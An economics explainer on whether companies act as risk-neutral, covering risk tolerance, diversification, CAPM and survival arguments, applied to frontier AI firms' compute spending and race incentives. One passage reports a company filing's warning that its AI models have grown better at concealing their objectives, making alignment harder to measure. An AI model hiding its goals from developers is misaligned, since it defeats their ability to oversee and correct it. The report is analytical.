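# Are AI companies risk-neutral? The economic assumption and what it implies for frontier AI

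## What does it mean to call a company risk-neutral?

In economics, a company is risk-neutral if it ranks its options by expected profit alone, regardless of how widely the possible results vary. It is indifferent between a project that earns a steady profit and one that is likely to end in either a fortune or nothing, provided both earn the same profit on average. Economists build this assumption into much of the theory of the firm, often without stating it, because it lets them replace a range of possible outcomes with a single number. They usually model individuals as risk-averse, meaning that a person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff.

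The assumption matters for frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general AI models. They commit very large sums years before they know what the money will earn, and some of their decisions affect the safety of people who have no stake in the companies. How much they build, and how fast, depends partly on whether they treat a small chance of an enormous gain as worth its expected value (the gain multiplied by its probability) or much less.

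### Expected value, utility and risk tolerance

Suppose a company must choose between $1bn for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $12bn and a 90% chance of nothing. The gamble's expected value is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.1 × $12bn + 0.9 × $0 = $1.2bn. Variance measures the spread of the outcomes as their average squared distance from the expected value, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses that spread in dollars. The standard deviation is zero for the sure $1bn and $3.6bn for the gamble, three times the gamble's expected value. This makes the gamble a high-variance bet, meaning that its possible results lie far apart. A risk-neutral company takes the gamble because $1.2bn is more than $1bn, despite the 90% chance of getting nothing.

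To describe companies that would refuse, economists use utility, a measure of how much a decision-maker values an outcome. In the standard theory, the decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If each further dollar adds the same utility, that option also has the highest expected value, and the decision-maker is risk-neutral. If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, the decision-maker is risk-averse. If each adds more, the decision-maker is risk-seeking and prefers a gamble to a sure sum equal to its expected value.

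The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a company values as much as the gamble. It equals the gamble's expected value if the company is risk-neutral and is lower if the company is risk-averse. The difference is the risk premium, which is the amount of expected profit the company would give up to avoid the risk.

The size of the premium depends on the company's risk tolerance, a sum of money that measures how large a gamble must be before its risk matters. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, reports the decision analyst Ronald Howard's rule of thumb that risk tolerance is roughly the amount R at which someone is indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin flip that wins R or loses half of R. A company with a risk tolerance of $5bn would be roughly indifferent to a coin flip that wins $5bn or loses $2.5bn. In Howard's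 interviews with senior executives, risk tolerance was typically about one-sixth of the book value of the company's equity, so a company with $30bn of equity on its books would have a risk tolerance of about $5bn.

The rule is most accurate for exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−x/R), a form in which risk tolerance stays the same however rich the company becomes. With R = $5bn, the utility of nothing is −1 and the utility of $12bn is −exp(−2.4), or about −0.091. The expected utility of the gamble is therefore 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−0.091), about −0.909. The sure sum with that same utility is about $0.48bn. This company refuses the gamble, since it can have $1bn instead. Raising R changes the answer:

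| Risk tolerance | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Choice against $1bn for sure |
|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $0.48bn | refuses |
| $10bn | $0.72bn | refuses |
| $29bn | about $1.00bn | close to indifferent |
| $50bn | $1.08bn | accepts |
| $500bn | $1.19bn | accepts |
| Risk-neutral | $1.20bn | accepts |

Risk neutrality is thus the far end of a scale, and a company can be risk-averse in principle yet choose as a risk-neutral one would in nearly every case. Smith also gives an approximation for small gambles, in which the certainty equivalent is close to the expected value, minus the variance divided by twice the risk tolerance. At R = $50bn, this gives $1.07bn, which is nearly right. At R = $5bn, it gives a value slightly below zero, which must be wrong because the gamble cannot lose money. The approximation fails when the stakes are large compared with the company's tolerance, which is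 also when risk attitudes matter most.

### Preferences, payoffs and beliefs

A company that turns down the gamble may not be risk-averse. Suppose that with no income from the project it would miss a debt payment, and that customers and staff would then leave, destroying another $0.5bn of value. The expected value is now $1.2bn − 0.9 × $0.5bn = $0.75bn, so a risk-neutral company takes the sure $1bn. Its preferences haven't changed, but the first description of the gamble left out part of the cost of failure. Smith notes that bankruptcy costs, the tax code and a company's reputation with its customers may all lead a risk-neutral firm to hedge, or pay for protection against risk. When he estimates how much risk tolerance a company should have, he counts costs of this kind as part of the payoff, so that his estimate reflects only attitude to risk.

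Payoffs can also lead a risk-neutral company to prefer more variable outcomes. Limited liability has this effect when it lets shareholders escape part of a loss, and so does the freedom to adjust to changing conditions. Suppose a factory can hire more workers when its product's price is high and fewer when it is low, and that its profit grows with the square of the price. At a steady price of 10, it earns 100. If the price is instead 5 half the time and 15 the other half, it earns 25 or 225, an average of 125. The average price is the same, but expected profit is a quarter higher. *Optimal Investment Under Uncertainty* (Abel, 1983) addresses a dispute about how such uncertainty affects investment. Richard Hartman had shown in 1972 that, under a standard description of production, a competitive firm invests more when prices are more uncertain. Ten years later, Robert Pindyck found that this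 holds only under a condition on the firm's adjustment costs. The firm in Abel's analysis is risk-neutral, so neither side's argument depends on a taste for gambling.

Beliefs about the odds also affect a company's decision, separately from its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral company that put the chance of the $12bn at 8% would value the gamble at $0.96bn and decline it. The cautious company with a risk tolerance of $5bn would value the gamble at just over $1bn and accept it if an optimistic chief executive put the chance at 20%. An outsider who saw only the decision could not tell this company from a risk-neutral one that put the chance at 10%. Smith deals with the difficulty by assuming that managers and shareholders agree on every probability, which is a reasonable way to isolate risk attitudes in theory. Isolating them is much harder with a real company, which seldom publishes the probabilities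 behind its plans. A bold investment is therefore weak evidence of a bold attitude to risk unless we know something about what the decision-makers expected.

The usual definition also assumes that the company is trying to maximise money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that registers its shares for public sale, it must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company could give up expected profit for such a purpose and still be neutral about financial risk.

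### Risk-neutral pricing

Finance has a calculation method called risk-neutral pricing. The name causes confusion because using the method implies nothing about anyone's attitude toward risk.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $80 in a year, and interest rates are zero. Investors think the chance of the higher value is 60%, so they expect the share to be worth $104 on average. They will pay only $100 because they dislike the risk. An option is a contract that, in this case, lets its holder buy the share for $100 in a year's time. It will be worth $20 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A trader can get the same results by buying half a share for $50, using $40 of borrowed money. After repaying the loan, she has $20 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. This costs her $10 of her own money, so the option must cost $10 too, or someone could make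 a riskless profit from the difference.

An analyst can reach the same answer more quickly by finding the probability at which the share's expected value would equal its price, here 50%, and using it to average the option's payoffs: 0.5 × $20 = $10. This is called the "risk-neutral probability". Nobody takes it for the real chance, which is 60% and gives the option an average payoff of $12. The risk-neutral probability is lower because it is derived from the share price, which already reflects investors' dislike of risk. An analyst can therefore use risk-neutral pricing on behalf of a very cautious company. Smith describes a procedure he developed with Robert Nau that uses the risk-neutral method to value risks that trade on markets. For the company's private risks, which it cannot pass on through any market, the procedure uses certainty equivalents that reflect the company's own risk tolerance.

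### What the assumption changes in a textbook model

Sandmo's *On the theory of the competitive firm under price uncertainty* (1971) is the best-known demonstration that risk attitudes affect what a firm does. Sandmo's firm has to decide how much to produce before it sees the price, whereas the factory in the earlier example could adjust afterwards.

The firm makes x units, sells them at an uncertain price p, and pays a fixed cost F and a variable cost c(x) that rises more steeply as output grows. Its profit is px − c(x) − F. A risk-neutral firm considers only the average price, not how much the price might vary, and expands until the cost of one more unit equals that average. A risk-averse firm produces less because it values an extra unit at less than the average price. The extra unit earns most when the price is high, but the firm is already doing well then and values another dollar less.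 The unit loses money when the price is low and the firm can least afford the loss.

*Producer Attitudes toward Output Price Risk* (Bellemare, Lee and Just, 2019) contains a numerical version of the model. The variable cost is 2x^1.4, the fixed cost is 15 and the average price is $7. A risk-neutral firm produces about 9.9 units, whether or not the price is certain. If the price is equally likely to be $5 or $9, a firm with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $20 produces about 6.4 units.

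Sandmo's conclusion follows from his premises, but people do not reliably behave as it predicts. Bellemare and colleagues had students at two American universities and farmers in Peru's Lima province act as the producer for 20 rounds, for real money. In some rounds the price was $7 for certain, and in others it came from one of four distributions with the same average and different spreads. On average, players did not cut their output when the price went from certain to risky. Risk neutrality does not explain this, because a separate test showed that the vast majority of them were risk-averse. They produced more under a low level of price risk than under certainty, and at higher levels their output returned to about the original level. The subjects were individuals playing for roughly a day's earnings, or a few days' at most, so the experiment is weak evidence about large companies. But it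 does count against treating expected utility as an accurate description of the people who run them.

The prediction also depends on the firm caring only about profit. In *Marketed Surplus Under Risk*, Finkelshtain and Chalfant (1990) showed that risk and risk aversion may raise output among peasant households that eat part of what they grow.

### What a frontier AI company bets on

Much like Sandmo's firm, a frontier AI company that orders computing power has to choose a quantity before it knows how much revenue that quantity will bring in. Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026 lists $900.9bn of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing and some running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said that with too little capacity customers go to competitors,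 and with too much the company may not earn enough to pay for it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of the company's customers have contracts that let them cut their usage or leave at little or no notice. If Sandmo's result carries over, a risk-averse company would order less capacity than a risk-neutral one with the same forecast of demand.

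Much of that computing power goes into research, where it is uncertain whether an idea will work at all. By Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $9.7bn on computing and infrastructure for developing future models in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4bn it spent on serving customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as basing the core business plan on "closing the loop", or using AI systems to improve AI systems, and on the claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. On that reading, the research is closer to the 10% chance of $12bn than to the steady $1bn, except that the company may not have a sure sum if it declines the gamble.

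A company can also gamble on speed by developing faster and testing less. Researchers have modelled this choice with simple games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one in which two companies race for at least five rounds, after which the race has a one-in-five chance of ending each round. A company that plays Safe pays a cost and moves forward one step, while one that plays Unsafe moves forward one and a half steps and adds to its risk of a setback. When the race ends, the leader takes the prize but then faces its accumulated risk, and a setback wipes out both the prize and everything it earned during the race. A related experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), was designed to test whether people respond mainly to the size of the risk, their attitude to risk, or whether they are ahead or behind.

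The designers of a game can set the odds of a setback and make it fall entirely on the company that took the chance. A real company does not have odds set for it, and its setbacks can also harm others. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warns investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment, meaning how far they act as their developers intend, "may decline as a result". In the same filing, Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Harm on that scale would fall mostly on other people, and a company that ranks its options by expected profit counts that harm only up to the amount the company itself stands to lose.

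## Why do economists expect companies to act as if they were risk-neutral?

Economists expect companies to act as if they were risk-neutral, though few believe that the people who own and run them are indifferent to risk. They give two reasons. First, shareholders who each own a small part of a company and hold many other assets lose little when one of its gambles fails, so they want it to maximize expected profit. Second, competition may ruin companies that pursue anything else, whatever their owners want. These reasons are independent. For example, a founder with his whole fortune in one company has good cause to avoid risk, but his rivals might still force him to take it.

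### A small share of a large gamble

The diversification argument starts from the premise that managers should choose on behalf of shareholders. Smith notes that courts have generally supported this because managers owe shareholders a duty of loyalty. He adds the modest requirement that a company should never pick an option if some shareholders prefer the alternative and the rest are indifferent. He also assumes that the company's gambles are independent of everything else that affects the shareholders' wealth.

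Suppose a shareholder has a risk tolerance of ρ and owns a fraction s of the company. When the company takes a gamble that pays x, she receives sx. With exponential utility, she values this at −exp(−sx/ρ). A company with a risk tolerance of ρ/s would value the whole payoff x the same way, so she would like the company to have that tolerance, which rises as her share shrinks.

In Smith's example, a shareholder with a risk tolerance of $100,000 has $10,000 invested in a company worth $10bn. She owns a millionth of the company, so she wants it to act as if its risk tolerance were $100,000 ÷ 0.000001 = $100bn, ten times the company's value.

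The same result can be written more simply. If p is the shareholder's risk tolerance as a fraction of her wealth, and f is the fraction of her wealth invested in the company, she wants the company's risk tolerance to be p/f times its value. Her wealth and the company's size both cancel out. If the shareholder in the example has $600,000 in total, p is one-sixth, f is 1.67% and the ratio is 10. A manager with the same p who has everything invested in the company wants a ratio of one-sixth.

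That difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a company worth $30bn must choose between $1bn for sure and a 10% chance of $12bn. The shareholder with 1.67% of her wealth at stake wants the company to have a risk tolerance of $300bn, so she values the gamble at $1.18bn and would take it. The manager wants a tolerance of $5bn, values the gamble at $0.48bn and would take the sure sum. They disagree even though they accept the same odds and are equally cautious relative to their own wealth.

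People's values of p vary widely. Smith cites a survey of 51- to 61-year-olds by Robert Barsky and colleagues in which the median was about one-seventh, a tenth of people were at or below about 1/25, and a tenth were above about one-half. His calculations give these ratios of desired risk tolerance to company value:

| Share of wealth in the company | Bold owner (p = 1/2) | Typical owner (p = 1/6) | Very cautious owner (p = 1/25) |
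|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 17 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 10 | 3.3 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Smith concludes that if shareholders have no more than 5% of their wealth in a company, the company's risk tolerance should be at least as large as its value. For a gamble whose standard deviation is a tenth of the company's value, the risk premium is at most about 0.5% of that value, and an analyst can usually ignore it.

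A gamble on the whole company is different. If a coin flip would either double the value of the $30bn company or destroy it, a shareholder who wants a ratio of 10 would need about $1.5bn of extra expected value to accept the gamble, while one who wants a ratio of 1 would need about $13bn. For stakes this large, Smith recommends discussing the decision with shareholders and perhaps holding a vote.

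### Spreading risk and sharing it

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind used similar arithmetic in 1970 to argue that when the public bears the risk of a public investment, the government should ignore the uncertainty and judge the project by its expected value. Their explanation, quoted in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979), is that the government spreads the risk of each investment over a great many people. The result does not depend on the government having many projects whose gains and losses cancel out.

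Dividing a risk among more people reduces its total cost, because the cost to each person depends on the variance of her share, and variance grows with the square of the amount at stake. If n people split a project equally, each bears 1/n² of its variance, so the total cost across all n is proportional to 1/n. If everyone has a risk tolerance of $100,000, the 10% chance of $12bn from earlier has a total risk premium of about $65m when split among a million people, or $65 each. Split among 100 million people, the total is about $0.65m, less than a cent each.

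A company with many small shareholders can spread risk in the same way. If n shareholders own equal shares, s is 1/n, and Smith's ρ/s becomes nρ, the sum of their individual tolerances.

The calculation holds only if the project's payoff is unrelated to people's other income. Let σ² be the variance of the project's payoff and C its covariance with each person's other income, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. For small risks, the total cost is approximately

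σ²/(2nρ) + C/ρ.

Spreading the project among more owners shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged. If a project does badly in the same years that its owners lose their jobs and savings, adding owners does not reduce that part of the risk.

*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) points out that the theorem also assumes a project has no further effects on public finances. Public projects often do have such effects. An irrigation project, for example, raises farmers' incomes and therefore the taxes they pay.

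The capital asset pricing model, a theory of the return that investors demand from a risky asset, separates the same two kinds of risk. Idiosyncratic risk is particular to one company, and an investor can remove it by holding many companies. If she puts equal amounts into 100 shares, each with an independent standard deviation of 50%, the standard deviation of her whole portfolio is only 5%. Systematic risk affects the whole economy, so it remains however many shares she owns. In the model, investors demand extra return only for systematic risk:

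required return = r + β(m − r).

Here r is the riskless interest rate and m is the expected return on the market as a whole. The asset's beta, β, is the covariance of its return with the market's return, divided by the variance of the market's return.

Suppose the sure $1bn and the gamble both pay out in a year, the riskless rate is 4% and the market's expected return is 9%. The sure sum is worth $0.96bn today. If the gamble's result is unrelated to the market, its beta is zero and it is worth $1.2bn ÷ 1.04 = $1.15bn. With a beta of 2, the required return is 14% and the gamble is worth $1.05bn. The sure sum is the better choice only if the gamble's beta exceeds about 4.

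A company that follows this model is risk-neutral about idiosyncratic risk but demands compensation for systematic risk. The model therefore supports full risk neutrality only for gambles unrelated to the wider market, and whether the large bets of frontier AI companies qualify is debatable.

### Whether the owners agree

Even diversified owners may want different things. According to *Optimal Financial Policies for a Group* (Chen and Lambrecht, 2022), the theory of public companies usually gets around this by assuming that all stockholders want the company to maximise shareholder value, whatever their personal preferences. An investor who wants more cash can sell some shares, and one who wants more risk can borrow to buy more.

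Smith shows how a company's owners can disagree when they do not trade shares. Three people own equal shares of a company that faces an even chance of $5m or nothing. Because their attitudes to risk differ, they want the company to value this gamble at $1.99m, $2.18m and $2.20m. If the alternative were a sure $2.1m, one owner would prefer it and the other two would prefer the gamble. Requiring the company to act in its shareholders' interests does not determine which it should choose. When Smith lets the three trade, the less cautious owners end up with more of the company, and all three value the gamble at about $2.15m.

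Trading brings the owners close to agreement, but the company's market price is still not a reliable guide to their interests. In Smith's example, the gamble would sell for $1.80m, so a company that maximised its market price would choose a sure $2m instead, although all three owners prefer the gamble. The price is lower than the gamble's worth to the owners because it reflects the value of one more small piece. The cost of risk grows with the square of the stake, so the last piece an owner holds adds about twice as much risk cost, for its size, as her holding does on average.

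This matters less for a company with many small shareholders. If the shareholders' risk tolerance were $100bn, they would value the 10% chance of $12bn at about $1.14bn, and its market price would be about $1.07bn. The company would make the wrong choice by following the price only if the alternative were a sure sum between those two amounts. Smith adds that the discrepancy disappears if investors can perfectly hedge every uncertainty by trading.

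Private companies have no share price to follow, and an owner may depend on the company for most of her income. Chen and Lambrecht show that a group of owners can still give each member the outcome she would choose if she ran the company with her own stake. The more cautious owners get something like preferred stock, with earlier but capped payouts, while the least cautious gets something like ordinary shares. The company's choices then move toward those of its least risk-averse owner as it grows richer, with more borrowing and investment, and toward those of its most risk-averse owner as it grows poorer.

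### Whether the owners decide

The risk tolerances that decision analysts have recorded in real companies are much lower than those Smith recommends. Besides Howard's figure of one-sixth of book equity, Smith cites Peter McNamee and John Celona, who suggested about 20% of a company's market value, and Michael Walls and colleagues, who studied oil exploration and suggested a quarter of the exploration unit's annual budget. He also cites a study by Walls and James Dyer, which estimated risk tolerance from the investments that oil and gas companies made and found much smaller figures. For Smith's $10bn company, the 20% rule gives a tolerance of $2bn, a fiftieth of what the small shareholder wants.

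Managers may be acting on their own preferences. If p is one-sixth and all their wealth is in the company, they would want a risk tolerance close to Howard's figure. Alternatively, the analysts may have left out some of the costs of financial distress, and so mistaken a sensible fear of bankruptcy for a dislike of risk. Smith doubts that this explains the whole gap, because an analysis by Eric Bickel suggested that such costs are too small.

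Smith believes that most managers try to serve their shareholders but judge each gamble in isolation and feel losses more keenly than equal gains. Their companies' performance evaluations reinforce the habit. He describes a management team that became comfortable with bolder policies after a long discussion about "playing the odds". If he is right, better analysis could bring companies closer to risk neutrality, but it would do much less if managers are protecting their own wealth.

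The records come largely from interviews and the oil and gas industry, so we can infer little from them about how cautious any particular AI company is. But they show that diversified ownership is not enough to make a company act as if it were risk-neutral, because the preferences of whoever controls its decisions also matter. At an AI company, that person may be a founder with most of his wealth in its shares.

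### Selection by competition

The selection argument assumes that companies behave in different ways, that profitable ones grow, and that unprofitable ones eventually run out of money. If maximising expected profit also gives a company the best chance of surviving, the companies left in the market will act as profit maximisers, whatever their shareholders want and even if nobody in them has calculated an expected value.

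Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that natural selection operates among companies but did not claim that it produces profit maximisers. He thought "profit maximisation" had no clear meaning under uncertainty. One option may have a higher average profit and another a narrower spread, and he considered it nonsense to ask which is the maximum. To survive, a company needs "realized positive profits, not maximum profits", so it only has to do better than its actual competitors.

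To show how selection can work without foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an economist who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be driving later. He also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to "venturesome and lucky" people instead of careful ones. That is a reason to expect risk-takers among the successful, but risk-takers do not necessarily value every gamble at its expected value.

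Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in 1953, writing that firms behave "as if they were seeking rationally to maximize their expected returns" (quoted in Dutta and Radner, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, 1999). A business that happens to behave this way prospers and gains resources to expand, while one that does not tends to lose resources and can survive only with outside money. In a footnote, Friedman mentioned the hypothesis that decision-makers rank uncertain options by the average amount of money they would bring in, which is what risk neutrality means. He suggested that this hypothesis perhaps applied better to firms than to individuals.

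Later work supports part of Friedman's claim. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, study an economy in which firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. If owners are equally patient and some firms consistently earn more on their investments by maximising profit, those firms drive the others out. But the model has no uncertainty, so it cannot show whether competition favours a particular attitude to risk. The result can also fail when firms can raise money from investors who disagree about which firms are profitable. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, investors with mistaken beliefs grow richer and keep funding firms that do not maximise profit.

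### Why profit maximisers may fail

Dutta and Radner add uncertainty and bankruptcy, and reach the opposite conclusion to Friedman. In their model, a company has a capital reserve that grows with earnings and shrinks with losses, and the company fails if the reserve reaches zero. The owner chooses when to pay out money and, within limits, how large and how variable the earnings are. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, with later payouts discounted, because an owner who maximised total earnings would never pay investors anything.

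When a company's reserve is low, keeping another dollar is worth more than paying it out, because it helps protect the company from failure. That protection is worth less as the reserve grows, until at some level, which Dutta and Radner call b*, a dollar is worth the same inside the company as outside it. A profit maximiser pays out nothing below b* and any excess above it, so its reserve never exceeds b*. Each time the reserve reaches b*, there is some chance that a run of losses will wipe it out before it returns there. Such a run is certain to come eventually, and the average time until it does is finite.

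A more cautious company can last forever. Suppose it earns an average of m a year, with a variance of v, and pays out a constant w that is less than m. If it starts with a reserve of y, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/v).

With average earnings of $1bn, a standard deviation of $2bn, payouts of $0.5bn and a reserve of $4bn, the company has a 63% chance of never failing. With a reserve of $10bn, the chance is 92%. The company gives up some expected profit, but its reserve tends to grow, which makes failure less and less likely.

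A company that doesn't maximise profit can still attract investors if it is productive enough. Investors in the model are risk-neutral and want the best return they can get, but the most productive companies can pay the market rate of return without maximising profit. Their owners can use what they earn above that rate to build up reserves. As new companies enter the market, the ones that survive this way accumulate while profit maximisers keep failing, until maximisers are a negligible fraction of all companies.

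The result concerns the very long run, and a maximiser could be in business for centuries before it fails. Failure also doesn't prove that maximising was a mistake, since maximising gives the highest discounted payouts on average. Dutta and Radner note that Friedman's argument would hold if others could copy the most productive business instantly and without limit. The threat of a takeover may stop managers from building up very large reserves, and investors may rescue a failed company if the cost of refinancing it is low enough. Dutta and Radner's preliminary results on competition between products suggested that profit maximisers would not necessarily outlast their rivals, but would not necessarily fail either.

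The model also shows why a company's choices don't reliably reveal its attitude to risk. The profit-maximising company in the model is risk-neutral about payouts, but when its reserve is close to zero, it acts as if it cared only about survival. As the reserve grows, the company accepts more variable earnings in return for a higher average, even though its preferences have not changed.

Work on biological selection also suggests that maximising an average can be a poor way to survive. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that selection favours logarithmic utility. With a probability approaching 1, a population with any other preference becomes vanishingly small relative to one with logarithmic utility. Someone with logarithmic utility has a risk tolerance equal to her wealth, which makes her bolder than most people in Barsky's survey.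 She is still risk-averse and would refuse any gamble that might cost her everything.

Companies with market power, meaning they can influence prices, may survive for another reason. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that such a company can benefit from giving up profit if this reduces its profit-maximising rivals' chances of survival more than its own. This objection applies even if all companies have the same attitude to risk, and it is most relevant to industries with few competitors.

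### Judging risk from the survivors

Suppose 1,000 bold companies each have an 80% chance of growing by 40% in any year and a 20% chance of failing. Another 1,000 cautious companies grow by 5% every year without risk. The bold companies have the higher expected growth, at 12% a year.

After ten years, about 107 of the bold companies remain, each 29 times its original size. Together they are almost twice as large as all the cautious companies combined. Anyone who studied only these survivors would see 40% growth every year and no losses, so the strategy would look almost riskless, even though about nine in ten of the companies that tried it have failed.

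Selection can favour bold companies over a decade but cautious ones over 50 years. After 50 years, the expected value of a bold company is 289 times its starting value, compared with about 11 times for a cautious one. But the higher figure depends on a tiny chance of an enormous gain, and there is only about a 1.4% chance that even one of the 1,000 bold companies still exists.

A company's long survival doesn't prove it had good judgement either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players passed the game on to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Alchian concluded that we can't tell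 whether a company survived for a century through skill or luck unless we know how many companies started, how often they gambled, and how large and risky their gambles were.

Companies may draw the wrong lesson from survivors too. Alchian expected companies to copy whatever successful ones had in common, because under uncertainty they have few better ways to choose a strategy. In the ten-year example, they would copy the bold strategy, which has a one-in-five chance of failure each year.

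## Can investors diversify away the risk of frontier AI?

Investors can diversify away only part of the risk of a frontier AI company. Someone who owns shares in all the leading developers has little reason to care which of them wins, but she still loses money if demand for AI is lower than expected across the industry.

Suppose demand for AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, one of two rival companies earns $40bn and the other earns nothing, and each is equally likely to win. If it is weak, neither earns anything. Each company has an expected profit of $10bn with a standard deviation of about $17bn. An investor who owns half of each company receives either $20bn or nothing, which has the same average but a standard deviation of $10bn, so she has removed two-thirds of the variance. Buying shares in more rivals would not remove the rest, because that variance comes from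 uncertainty about demand for AI as a whole.

### What a shared risk costs

If investors expect the market to earn 5% a year more than a riskless asset, the capital asset pricing model implies that a beta of 1.5 adds 7.5% a year to the return they require from a company. That cuts the present value of an expected payoff five years away by about 30%, since 1 ÷ 1.075⁵ is about 0.70.

This can change a company's decision. If the earlier choice were between $1bn for sure and a 10% chance of $12bn, both paid in five years, and the riskless interest rate were 4%, the sure sum would be worth $0.82bn today. The gamble would be worth $0.99bn if its result were unrelated to the market, and $0.70bn if its beta were 1.5. A beta of about 0.8 would make the sure sum the better choice, compared with about 4 when the payoffs were a year away. The longer a company has to wait for its revenue, the more its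 decision depends on how much of the risk is systematic.

The model also assumes that shareholders are diversified. *Under-Diversification and Idiosyncratic Risk Externalities* (Iachan, Silva and Zi, 2020) studies an economy in which each investor can buy shares only in nearby companies. These investors cannot diversify away the risks particular to those companies, so they demand extra return for bearing them too. A founder or early backer with most of her wealth in one AI company is in a similar position.

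### How a new technology becomes a shared risk

The risk of a new technology can start out idiosyncratic and become systematic later. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models an economy with a large old sector and a tiny new one that uses the technology. Nobody knows how much the technology would raise productivity, but investors learn by watching the new sector. If their estimate rises high enough, the old sector adopts the technology and cannot go back. The estimate has to be higher if adoption is costly, if investors are more risk-averse, or if they are less certain of the estimate.

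Bad news about the technology harms only the tiny new sector while adoption is unlikely, but it affects everyone's wealth once adoption is likely. In the simulations that end in adoption, the new sector's beta falls slightly at first and then doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. With a market premium of 5%, that doubling alone would reduce the value of a payoff five years away by about 16%.

Pástor and Veronesi find similar patterns in history. The beta of the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, measured against shares on the older New York exchanges, rose from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002, as the internet spread. The beta of American railroad shares rose sharply in the 1850s and fell soon after 1857. By then, the railroads had begun to expand west of the Mississippi.

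They also use the model to explain why shares in new technologies often soar and then crash. Good news about productivity raises prices at first, but as adoption nears, investors demand a higher return, which eventually lowers prices despite the good news. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applied the idea to AI and predicted that AI companies' price-to-earnings ratios would fall as the technology's economic significance became clearer.

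Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model and found that the crash depends on the artificial assumption that the economy decides on a single fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outcome from never adopting to adopting immediately, so systematic risk jumps. If companies can adopt at any time, the risk rises smoothly and, under the original settings, share prices keep climbing. The mechanism also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, but internet companies' profitability was falling when their shares collapsed.

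This dispute is about crashes. Both sides accept that the risk becomes systematic as adoption approaches, and Gutierrez and Ready think AI should already be partway through that shift. They cite a survey in which about 70% of firms were actively incorporating AI.

### How much of the market depends on AI

AI companies already make up a large part of the market that investors would use to diversify. Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis* reports a count by the broker-comparison site BestBrokers, which found that 218 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had material exposure to AI. They were worth about $42.4tn in July 2026, or 62% of the index. Makers of AI chips and hardware alone accounted for 18%. BestBrokers used a broad definition that includes utilities and industrial suppliers. A narrower count by the newsletter The Kobeissi Letter, reported in BeInCrypto's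 *AI Swallows Wall Street*, puts AI-linked companies at 45% of the index. It also puts AI-related debt at 15.4% of investment-grade bonds, so an investor who moves from shares to corporate bonds does not entirely escape the risk.

Diversification protects investors much less when their holdings move together. If each pair of shares in the earlier portfolio of 100 has a correlation of 0.3, the portfolio's standard deviation is about 28% instead of 5%, and adding more shares with the same correlation cannot bring it below 27%. Capital Group's *How AI is reshaping U.S. equity markets* describes this problem among the shares of the seven largest technology companies.

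Beta may understate the risk of companies that make up so much of the market. The average beta in an index, weighted by company value, is always 1. If AI companies made up 62% of the index and everything else had a beta of zero, the AI companies' beta would still be only 1.6. Their risk would mostly make the whole market more volatile, and investors might respond by demanding a higher premium on every share.

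Contracts and loans also tie the companies to one another. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?*, Andy Wu of Harvard Business School said OpenAI had promised contracts of $100bn to several suppliers, far more than its revenue could cover. The suppliers raised money to build data centres on the assumption that OpenAI would pay. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, has helped finance some of its own customers. Wu thought developers and specialist data-centre companies were the most exposed because they have no other business. He thought Microsoft, Amazon and Google were largely safe from financial distress because they have many customers who do not depend on AI.

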